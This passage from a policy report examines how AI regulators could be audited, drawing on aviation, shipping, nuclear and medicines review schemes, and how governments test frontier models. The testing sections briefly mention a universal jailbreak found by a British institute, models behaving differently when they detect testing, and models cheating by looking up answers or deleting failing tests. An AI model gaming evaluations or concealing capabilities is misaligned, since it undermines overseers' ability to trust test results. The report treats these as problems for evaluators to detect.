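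ICAO's Assembly approved the audits by consensus in October 1998, and they began the next year. Each government had to sign a standard agreement that it could not alter. But delegates in Montreal thought their governments would never support an ICAO blacklist of its own members, and the Assembly urged states to use the results only for safety purposes. ICAO released the results in stages. From 1999 other governments could read a summary of each audit. From 2004 they could read the whole report, and the public could read a summary. In 2010 the Assembly asked for a way to make the most serious warnings public.

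Under the compulsory audit programme, coverage rose from about a third of members to almost all. ICAO's *The Status of Safety Oversight* (2006) reports that auditors reached 181 states between 1999 and 2004. They could not visit Afghanistan, Burundi, Iraq, Liberia, Sierra Leone, Solomon Islands or Somalia, mainly because of security. While auditing other countries, they came across aircraft and crews with papers issued by some of these seven states. Crew members suggested that licences were being issued by correspondence, through a mailbox in a third country. The programme therefore missed some of the regulators that most needed an audit, even though it was compulsory.

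Some states stopped cooperating after ICAO audited them. Seven, including Djibouti and Nauru, never sent a plan for fixing their problems or answered ICAO's reminders. Eight others sent plans, but ICAO could not arrange a follow-up visit, usually because the government reported no progress or did not reply.

ICAO revisited 162 states. The average share of requirements that states had not implemented fell from 32.6% in the initial audits to 17.5% after the follow-ups. That is a large improvement in a few years, although the second figure probably understates the share for the whole membership, since ICAO did not revisit the least responsive governments.

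### How shipping audits became compulsory

A merchant ship is subject mainly to the law of its flag state, the country where it is registered, and some flag states enforce safety rules poorly. A UN commission on sustainable development asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for binding measures to deal with this. In June 2002, nineteen governments proposed that the IMO audit its members (IMO (2013)). The audits also came to cover countries' duties as port and coastal states, because some members wanted those examined too.

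Governments first made the IMO's audits voluntary. According to the IMO's *Historic background*, 67 member states underwent audits between September 2006 and December 2015, the same number that ICAO assessed in its first two years. In November 2009, only three years after the audits began, the IMO's Assembly endorsed a timetable for making them compulsory. The IMO made them compulsory from January 2016 by amending existing treaties on subjects such as safety at sea, pollution and crew training.

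By March 2023 the IMO had audited 100 states under the compulsory scheme. It finished the first cycle in 2026 with 168, or 94% of its members, and will begin the second in July 2027 (IMO). The compulsory scheme thus brought in about two and a half times as many countries as the voluntary one over a similar period. The assessors are still largely peers, because the IMO forms its teams from government-nominated officials, along with its own staff.

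The IMO was able to add a duty to undergo review to conventions that most shipping nations had already joined, but governments have no comparable treaty on AI to amend.

### Nuclear regulators are reviewed by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material under binding agreements, but its reviews of how well a country regulates nuclear safety are voluntary. It has run these reviews, called the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, since 2006.

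A government normally makes its request two or three years ahead and spends several months assessing itself. A team of 12 to 21 people, mostly senior regulators from other countries, then visits for 9 to 15 days to read documents, interview staff and watch inspectors at work. The IAEA chooses the team in consultation with the host. A government can ask to leave out particular agencies or types of facility if it explains why. The IAEA encourages countries to publish the final report but doesn't require them to. It suggests a follow-up visit two to four years later.

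The IAEA completed 149 of these missions from 2006 to 2024, about eight a year. They covered fewer than 149 countries because some have had several. Lithuania, for example, had missions in 2016 and 2020 before its latest one, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

How often a country is reviewed again depends largely on its own government. The United States hosted a review in 2010, which covered only power reactors, and a follow-up in 2014. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024) sets out the options for another review, including not having one. Gavrilas, a senior manager at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended reviewing only radioactive materials, such as those used in hospitals and industry, and wrote that pulling staff away from reactor licensing in the next few years could be an "unacceptable risk to the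 reputation of the agency".

One commissioner, Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-24-0076*, voted for a full review, arguing that it would raise confidence in American nuclear exports and that European countries typically have one every ten years. The commission chose the narrower option in November 2025 and told its staff to wait three years before requesting it (Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*). With the usual notice, the visit would take place in about 2030 or 2031. No date has been set for another review covering reactors.

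An AI regulator with the same freedom could invite reviewers to study its rules on hiring software and leave frontier models out. But a country may voluntarily admit reviewers whom it would refuse if the review were mandatory. China asked for a full review of its nuclear regulator, and the team of 24 included regulators from the United States and Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

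Governments had a chance to make nuclear safety reviews compulsory after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Under an early draft of the IAEA's action plan, countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews". Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that by late August the draft only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily. The IAEA also dropped proposals to review a tenth of the world's roughly 440 reactors in three years and to pick them at random. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, China, India and Pakistan were among the countries that stressed national responsibility, while France wanted stricter international action. Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards", according to Energy Daily.

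European countries return so regularly partly because EU law requires them to, even though the IAEA's own system is voluntary. A 2009 directive obliges member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least once every ten years.

### Medicines regulators and the reward for a good grade

The World Health Organization (WHO) also assesses a country's medicines regulator only on request. The regulator first grades itself against more than 250 indicators, covering functions such as approving medicines, inspecting factories and following up side effects. A team led by the WHO then checks the grades and agrees a plan for improvement. The regulator receives a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1 a country has only some elements of a regulatory system, at level 2 the system performs some of the essential functions, at level 3 it is stable and works well, and at level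 4 it performs at an advanced level and keeps improving. Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, in 2018.

Regulators at level 3 or above can apply for a further examination of how they perform in practice, and those that pass become WHO Listed Authorities. The regulators of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland were the first, in October 2023. Other countries can rely on a listed authority's decisions instead of repeating its work, which shortens the wait for a medicine in a country with few experts of its own.

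The grade is worth a great deal of money to vaccine exporters. UN agencies such as UNICEF buy vaccines that the WHO has approved in advance, and a manufacturer can apply for that approval only if its home regulator has a good enough grade. India and China opposed compulsory nuclear reviews in 2011, but both had vaccine makers that stood to gain customers, and both have let the WHO assess their vaccine regulators and have reached level 3. A country that makes no vaccines has much less reason to ask for an assessment, except to get help improving its regulator.

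This is the closest existing model for voluntary certification of AI regulators. It needs a large buyer that requires the certificate, as UNICEF does. An AI certifier might get similar results if a group of governments agreed to buy AI systems for their hospitals and tax offices only from countries with certified regulators.

### What exists for AI

Two voluntary systems already collect information on how AI is governed, and neither assesses a regulator's work.

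In the first, companies report on themselves. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting system for it. A company answers a questionnaire about how it identifies and manages risks, protects its models, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The OECD does not check the answers. If a company reports that it tests every model for help with making weapons, a reader can't tell from the report how good the tests were, or whether any government looked at them.

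The second system, run by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, assesses countries. UNESCO's members, then 193, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and its Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government find out how prepared it is to apply the recommendation. Local experts work with the government and UNESCO to study the country's laws, social conditions, economy, education, research and technical infrastructure. By 2025 more than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment, a much wider reach than that of the OECD's system.

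That makes UNESCO's work useful preparation for an audit, but it falls far short of one. An assessment might establish that a country has a data protection authority and a national AI strategy. It doesn't include a review of sample cases to find out why the authority approved a particular model, and a country found unprepared faces no consequences. Joint tests by AI security and safety institutes also leave regulators' decisions unchecked, because they examine models.

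### Is a volunteer more candid?

The usual argument for voluntary review is that a government will admit its problems if it has asked for advice but hide them if it faces a penalty. ICAO's first assessments probably benefited from this candor, since no other government saw the results.

Regulators worry about their reputations even when a review carries no penalty. When US nuclear officials planned for their next voluntary review, Gavrilas proposed writing papers in advance on where American rules differ from the IAEA's standards, partly so that staff would have a "focused and consistent message" for their interviews with the reviewers. Critics associate this kind of preparation with compulsory audits, though it isn't dishonest and the papers would help the reviewers understand an unfamiliar system.

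A mandatory audit can penalize concealment, as ICAO's "Show me" rule does, but a regulator might still gain by making its files look better. An AI certifier could reduce that temptation by having a separate team offer each regulator a confidential trial audit a year or two before the mandatory one. An understaffed regulator could then use the findings to ask its finance ministry for more people before foreign governments learned of the shortage.

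Confidentiality has a price if the regulator is already approving dangerous models. An exception modelled on ICAO's significant safety concerns would be sensible.

A stronger advantage of voluntary review is that it could start early, with a few willing countries, while the standards were still rough. The certifier could then learn from its mistakes before much trade depended on the results. The weakness is that many countries may not take part. Most of ICAO's members did not ask for an assessment in the 1990s, and most of the IMO's members did not in the following decade. If careful regulators are the most likely to volunteer for AI reviews, the certifier will know least about the countries where a reckless developer would choose to operate.

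### Does voluntary review lead to mandatory audit?

Aviation moved from voluntary to mandatory reviews within four years, and shipping did so within ten. Nuclear regulation has not done so in twenty years, despite a major accident. Voluntary reviews can prepare for mandatory ones by training assessors and showing that a problem exists, but they evidently don't lead to them by themselves.

The difference probably lies in what governments expected to happen if they refused. In the 1990s, a country that rejected ICAO audits still faced American inspectors, who could limit its airlines' flights, so a common audit by an organisation it belonged to looked better. Trager and colleagues similarly suggest that a wider agreement on AI may be easier to reach if a small group might otherwise go ahead alone. Nuclear plants stay in one country, and their owners do not need a foreign government's permission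 to run them, so governments lost very little by refusing compulsory reviews in 2011.

Frontier models are more like aircraft in this respect, because their makers want foreign customers. However, foreign governments don't yet rate the American or Chinese AI regulators the way the FAA rates aviation authorities. The EU supervises foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in its market, which gives it some leverage over those companies but little over their governments. The United States and China also both favored national control of nuclear safety after Fukushima.

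The EU's nuclear directive suggests a step that the nine states that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 could take without other countries' agreement. They could promise one another to invite a review of their AI regulators every two years and to publish the reports. Reviewers would gain experience, and the signatories could no longer postpone a review because the timing was awkward. The reviews would cover regulators in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

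## What would an audit of an AI regulator examine?

No organisation has written an audit for AI regulators, so the one in this table is hypothetical. It takes most of its areas from ICAO's critical elements and, like the FATF's evaluations, assesses laws and results separately.

| Area | What the law should provide | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The regulator can demand a model, test it, and stop or reverse its release | Orders it has issued, and court rulings on them |
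| Independence | Protected terms for its leaders, and funding that neither developers nor ministers can cut at will | Drafts of contested decisions, records of meetings, and the next jobs of staff who left |
| Staff and computing | A budget and the freedom to hire specialists | Payroll, vacancies, computing bills and the backlog of cases |
| Licensing or notification | Developers must apply to the regulator, or at least inform it, before release | Files on a sample of models, with dates |
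| Model testing | A duty to test before release, with a stated result that counts as failure | Full test results, and changes that developers made because of them |
| Incident reporting | A deadline, and a definition that includes near misses | Reports received, compared with press coverage and public databases |
| Inspection | A right to enter offices and data centres and to read records | Inspection plans, reports and follow-up visits |
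| Penalties | Fines and bans large enough to matter to a big company | Fines collected, bans enforced and repeat offences |

The auditors should choose the files themselves, because a regulator asked for examples will offer its best work. They could list every large model that companies released in the country over the past year and ask for the file on each. If the list has 30 models and the regulator can produce 22 files, the auditors should start with the eight missing files. In the other 22, they would compare the date of each approval with the date of the test results.

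Independence is harder to verify from documents. Auditors could pick ten contested decisions, ask who outside the regulator saw each draft, and check what changed afterwards. They would also need to interview junior staff without their managers present. In many countries the ministry that oversees the AI regulator is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, so ministers may press the regulator for the same things developers want.

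Auditors could usefully compare the number of incidents reported to the regulator with the number recorded in newspapers and public databases. If those sources recorded twenty serious AI incidents in a country in a year and the regulator received reports of two, either companies are ignoring the duty to report or the definition of an incident is too narrow. The auditors would have to find out which.

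### Capability limits and use limits

An audit should grade a country's limits on AI capabilities separately from its limits on AI use, because they require different kinds of evidence, which different offices hold.

To audit enforcement of a capability limit, the auditor follows a model through testing and release. The auditor checks who tested it for the prohibited ability and whether they finished before the release. The auditor also checks whether the regulator could have stopped the release if the model had failed, and whether it has ever stopped one. One technical agency probably holds most of this information.

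To audit a use limit, the auditor follows a complaint. If the law bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, somebody has to notice that a call centre is doing it, an authority has to investigate, and the company has to stop or pay. The investigator may be a labour inspectorate or a data protection authority that has never tested a model. An audit of use limits would therefore cover several regulators, most of them older than the AI rules they apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that four in five of the public bodies it mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

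Their survey covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. It found 127 prohibitions, with nearly four times as many on what people do with a system as on what a system can do. Absolute prohibitions were the least likely to include a means of detecting breaches, and 27 of the 39 had none. Many of those 27 are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which rely on the police or complainants to notice breaches.

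### Why a certificate needs minimum marks

Suppose the certifier gives each of the eight areas a percentage score and weights them equally. A regulator that scores 95% in seven areas and 20% in model testing would average (7 × 95 + 20) ÷ 8 = 85.6%. If the pass mark were 80%, it would get its certificate. So would a regulator that scored zero in model testing and 95% in everything else, with an average of 83.1%.

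The average is misleading because the other marks depend on the testing. This regulator issues licences on time and keeps excellent records of them, but it uses tests that show very little to decide who gets one. Its inspectors then check that developers meet conditions based on the same tests.

Giving more weight to testing does not help much, because testing would have to count for more than a fifth of the total, instead of an eighth, before this regulator fell below 80%. A minimum mark is simpler. The certifier could require 80% overall and at least 70% for each of legal powers, model testing and penalties. A regulator without legal powers can only make requests, and the orders of one that never penalises anyone have little more effect than requests. The certifier would also need to mark laws and results separately within each area.

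A government just below a minimum mark has a strong reason to fight over that single mark, as happens with the FATF's ratings. Minimum marks could also be unfair to a country that has no frontier developer and can't afford a testing laboratory. The certifier could allow such a country to rely on a certified partner's tests, provided that the country's own regulator reads the results and has acted on them.

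### What an auditor would find in late 2026

Very few of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped would do well in an audit of model testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Two of those six require companies to evaluate the models they build: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would add similar duties, but none has passed.

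Self-assessment appeared in 90 of the 136 provisions, while 30 allowed for an independent assessor. Most provisions named a type of test without giving a threshold or defining failure. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which matter a great deal for assessing biological weapons risk, appeared only twice, in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in the British AI Security Institute's published approach.

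These findings are about texts, and practice can be better or worse. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so an auditor who counted only binding law would rate Japan too low. The researchers also acknowledge that they built their framework partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers the framework so fully.

**The European Union** would score highest of the five on legal powers. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Commission's AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Eleven jurisdictions in the mapping have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

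But these powers apply only to models already on the market. A developer needs no licence to release one, and the law does not require an outside tester. The detailed safety measures are in the code of practice, which binds only the companies that signed it. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, so an auditor visiting in December would have four months of enforcement to examine. The AI Office would also score lower on independence, since it is a department of the Commission, which wants a European AI industry. In regulating uses of AI, the EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

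**South Korea** has had a general AI law in force since January 2026. Its risk-management and assessment duties apply to both developers and companies that deploy AI, and the government can apply them to a model through a capability threshold or by designating it. Schwab and colleagues note that the act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The country's AI safety institute has no enforcement powers. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so an auditor probably wouldn't find any to examine.

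**The United Kingdom**, by contrast, might get the highest mark of the five for testing but would fail any reasonable minimum for legal powers. Its AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. It received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round the safeguards that works for almost any request) and published the result, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. But the institute has no statutory mandate, so it tests only what companies choose to submit and cannot make them change a model. Existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, can act within their own fields.

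**In the United States**, auditors would have difficulty deciding whom to visit, because no federal body licenses frontier models. The Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department.

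The United States came close to designing a regulator in the summer. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the country. Within days, news emerged that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan, with industry input (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

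Critics concentrated on independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of the safety specifications, though they could fund shared testing equipment. It adds that developers now give outsiders access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and that most people able to test frontier models work for private companies. An auditor would have asked the new body about each of these issues.

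The proposed US AI regulator does not exist. A draft executive order to create it circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that legislators had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Donald Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

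Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that a US federal regulator could not be independent because the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. If that reading is right, an American regulator would start with a low mark for independence however Congress designed it. Auditors could still give credit for safeguards the ruling does not affect, such as published reasons for each decision and test results that ministers or their equivalents cannot suppress.

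The US federal government influences AI releases even though it has no AI regulator. Gadinis reports that Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July, after the federal government approved. An auditor would ask which law the government relied on, and what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead without its approval. California has clearer duties, including a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, but a certifier would have to decide whether one state's rules can count toward the whole country's rating.

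**China** has a legal checkpoint, which the United States and Britain lack. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the filings and security assessments required for systems that can influence public opinion or social order. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments have also issued rules on generative AI services, labels for synthetic content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. An auditor would probably rate China highly on licensing. Its rating on capability limits would depend on what the assessments test. A check triggered by influence on public opinion may catch a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics but miss a model that can plan a cyberattack. Independence would be the weakest area, since the Cyberspace Administration answers to the Communist Party's leadership.

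With minimum marks for legal powers, model testing and penalties, none of the five could be confident of a certificate today.

### An existing rating of 24 countries

The closest thing to such an audit is a set of country ratings in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The ratings cover 24 countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The EU's directly applicable laws count toward the ratings of France, Germany and Italy, but the EU itself is not rated.

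Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave the country one of five tiers on each, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. To reach a tier, a country must meet all of its conditions, so a strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a country reaches tier A on controlling the deployment of AI only if one of its authorities has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country with a licensing law and published safety tests, but no such case, gets a B.

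The results fit the pattern of good rules and weak practice. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for setting and updating standards, but only six did for incident reporting and five for controlling deployment.

This method solves the problem of averages better than a single score would, and a certifier could copy it, but some of the conditions are crude. A regulator that persuades developers to fix every dangerous model before release can't reach tier A, because it has no suspension to show. Yet an authority could meet the suspension requirement by blocking one chatbot over its handling of personal data, even if nobody had tested what the chatbot could do. For red teaming, results published by any domestic institution count, including those in developers' own safety reports. The United States could therefore do well on that indicator because of its companies, with little contribution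 from its government.

The researchers also had to work from outside, so a "no" means they found no evidence in the sources they searched. They warn that an arrangement may exist without a public trace. Auditors who visited could ask to see unpublished records. The publisher, the World Internet Conference, is also not as neutral as a certifier would have to be. It is based in Beijing, researchers at Chinese institutions did most of the writing, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent contributed. The researchers say their assessment is not a ranking or a judgement of any country's capacity, and they give no overall scores.

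### Auditing without an agreed standard

An obvious objection is that there is no standard to audit against. California registered auditors for AI companies in September, and Gadinis asks, "But what are they inspecting against?" The question is harder to answer for regulators. None of the AI management standards that CEPA describes sets out what a competent AI regulator does. ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations, ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify them, and a European standard, published in July 2026, covers the quality controls of companies that provide high-risk systems.

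Countries also classify risk differently, so a system considered low-risk in one jurisdiction may be considered high-risk in another, as Wasi and colleagues point out. They propose attaching a machine-readable label to each AI system that lists its bias, energy use and data sources. The label would help companies that sell in several countries, but an auditor could not learn from it whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

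The objection is much stronger for model testing than for the rest of the audit. Auditors do not need a theory of dangerous capabilities to check whether a regulator has the power to stop a release, or whether a company paid its fine. A certifier could begin with these questions. For testing, it could at first hold each regulator to its own country's published thresholds. But a government could choose thresholds that no model would ever fail, so the certifier would still need a short list of dangers that every country must test for.

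Agreeing on the list would be easier than agreeing on its wording. Schwab and colleagues found loss of control described in four ways. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates state that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks government agencies about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. An auditor could check a kill switch quickly, but would struggle to decide what evidence shows compliance with the Emirati rule.

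Accounting offers a precedent for building a standard outside government, but a discouragingly slow one. Professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and industry insiders ran it for a quarter of a century. The committee gained a full-time board independent of the accounting firms only in 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards, Gadinis writes, though the United States still uses its own.

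An AI certifier could not take 28 years. It would have to publish a rough first edition and revise it often, because models soon become too capable for existing tests. A regulator that changed nothing could then score lower on its next audit because the tests it relied on had become too easy.

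## Can outsiders judge a country's tests of frontier models?

An auditor who grades a regulator on model testing has to decide how much to trust the regulator's test results. The regulator's file may show that a laboratory tested a new model before release and found that it couldn't help with a serious cyberattack, but another competent laboratory testing the same model that week might have found that it could. Government testers have disagreed by wide margins on much easier questions, including how well a model does school mathematics.

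### What testers do before a release

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could take over a company's computer network without expert help. The testers first write down what result would count as dangerous. They build a mock network with realistic weaknesses, give the model tools such as a command line, and tell it to take control of a particular machine. The model issues commands one at a time, using the output of each to choose the next. The testers run it many times, record how far it gets, and read the transcripts for faults in the test. They report their findings, ideally while the developer still has time to change or delay the model.

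If the model captures the machine, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and includes rewording the instructions, adding tools and allowing more attempts. The reliability of a finding of "no dangerous capability" therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit one. For example, if a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average, testers have a 10% chance of seeing it succeed in a single attempt, a 65% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in thirty.

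The computing budget matters most in long tasks. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a mock network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours to capture. UK AISI found that no model could capture it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute has also tested models on shorter cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A laboratory that applied that limit to the mock network would have reported that every model failed.

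The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* similarly reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from one million to ten million.

Testers have to choose how much to spend on a test, because scores can keep rising with the budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two mock networks. Each time the researchers multiplied the budget by the same factor, the models gained about the same amount, with no plateau. A sensible limit would be what a real attacker could afford, but two laboratories may reasonably disagree about how much criminals and hostile governments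 could spend.

Safeguards cause another kind of disagreement. A model on sale to the public usually refuses to plan a cyberattack, so testers who have only that version can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. They can look for a jailbreak, but if they don't find one, a more skilful team still might. Testing a version without the safeguards is much better, but for a closed model only the developer can supply one. The developer also decides how long the testers have before the release. Even if testers have full access and plenty of time, the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

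### What happened when governments tested the same models

Several governments have compared their testing methods directly. Their group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member, although the Beijing-based World Internet Conference put coordinated model evaluations first among its recommendations in November 2026.

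The network began with a pilot in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The table gives their scores out of 100 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
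| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs and found that the difference came from their limits on answer length and from how their software read the answers. About three fifths of the errors Singapore first counted came from faults in the test.

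The reading scores differed because the Americans wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, a gap more than twenty times as large as either team's stated margin of error. Those margins did not cover the effect of using a different prompt, so an auditor who read only "73.3 ± 0.4" would have thought the result far more certain than it was.

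These tests were easy, and the institutes acknowledged that two of them were probably no longer hard enough for the models. Tests for dangerous abilities leave testers many more choices, so larger disagreements seem likely.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which the network published in February 2025 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The exercise also compared AI graders with human graders.

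In July 2025, another exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the network's largest. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks across nine languages. The two models, which the institutes did not name, passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The highest pass rate in any language was 57% for one model and 35% for the other.

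A low pass rate did not always mean danger, however. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent that was asked for something harmful passed only if it refused outright. In some of the harmless tasks, an agent failed if it took a harmful step, but also if it refused the task or couldn't operate the tools. An auditor would need separate counts of these failures, because a regulator would need to respond very differently to an agent that leaks a password than to one that can't open a file.

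Two other AI models also graded the agents' work. One disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. A regulator that relied on such models to grade thousands of transcripts would probably approve some agents that people would have failed.

When Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests on two open models, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. That limit was adequate for those models, but it would have hidden the ability of the stronger ones that later captured "The Last Ones". A fixed international rule on token limits could therefore go out of date within a year or so. The agents also ran into software bugs in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of the failures may have been the testers' fault.

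### Who runs the tests

By November 2026 the network had published only these three exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published reports to establish what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. The paper found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise.

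Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and translated others into Kiswahili, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring method. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice grading mistakes had the least control over the graders. They also caution that the reports may leave out some work, and that Canada or Kenya may have chosen its role.

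When a country relies on a certified partner's tests, its own regulator should be able to choose what to test, read the full logs and have a doubtful test repeated. If the regulator receives only a summary, the auditor should credit the partner with the testing.

Even a country with a strong laboratory can lose access to the models. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to secure US systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By 11 October it had reversed the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing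 of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

An audit of Britain in late September would have found skilled testers whose access to two leading developers' newest models depended on a decision in Washington. An auditor should therefore ask what right a laboratory has to receive models, as well as how well it tests them. This might be difficult to find out in the United States, where the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

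### The network's 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the network issued its first guidance on good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testing organisations, but much of it could serve as an auditor's list of records to request:

- the exact version of the model, the company that hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on;
- every change the testers made to the prompts and settings, with the reason and the effect;
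- full logs of what the model received and produced, and of how any AI grader scored it;
- a comparison of the AI grader's scores with human scores on a sample;
- checks for cheating, such as a model that searched for the answers online or deleted a test it was failing.

The guidance also tells testers to keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from the ones they use for the final score. This stops a team from tuning its prompts to the final questions. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final run, with a handful set aside for early experiments. An auditor can check the separation by comparing the two sets.

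The guidance covers only tests that software can grade, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do something they couldn't otherwise do, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. A regulator deciding whether to stop a dangerous release would depend heavily on the kinds of test it leaves out. The network also leaves open what a laboratory with little money should do first, which matters a great deal to smaller countries.

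### How other fields check their laboratories

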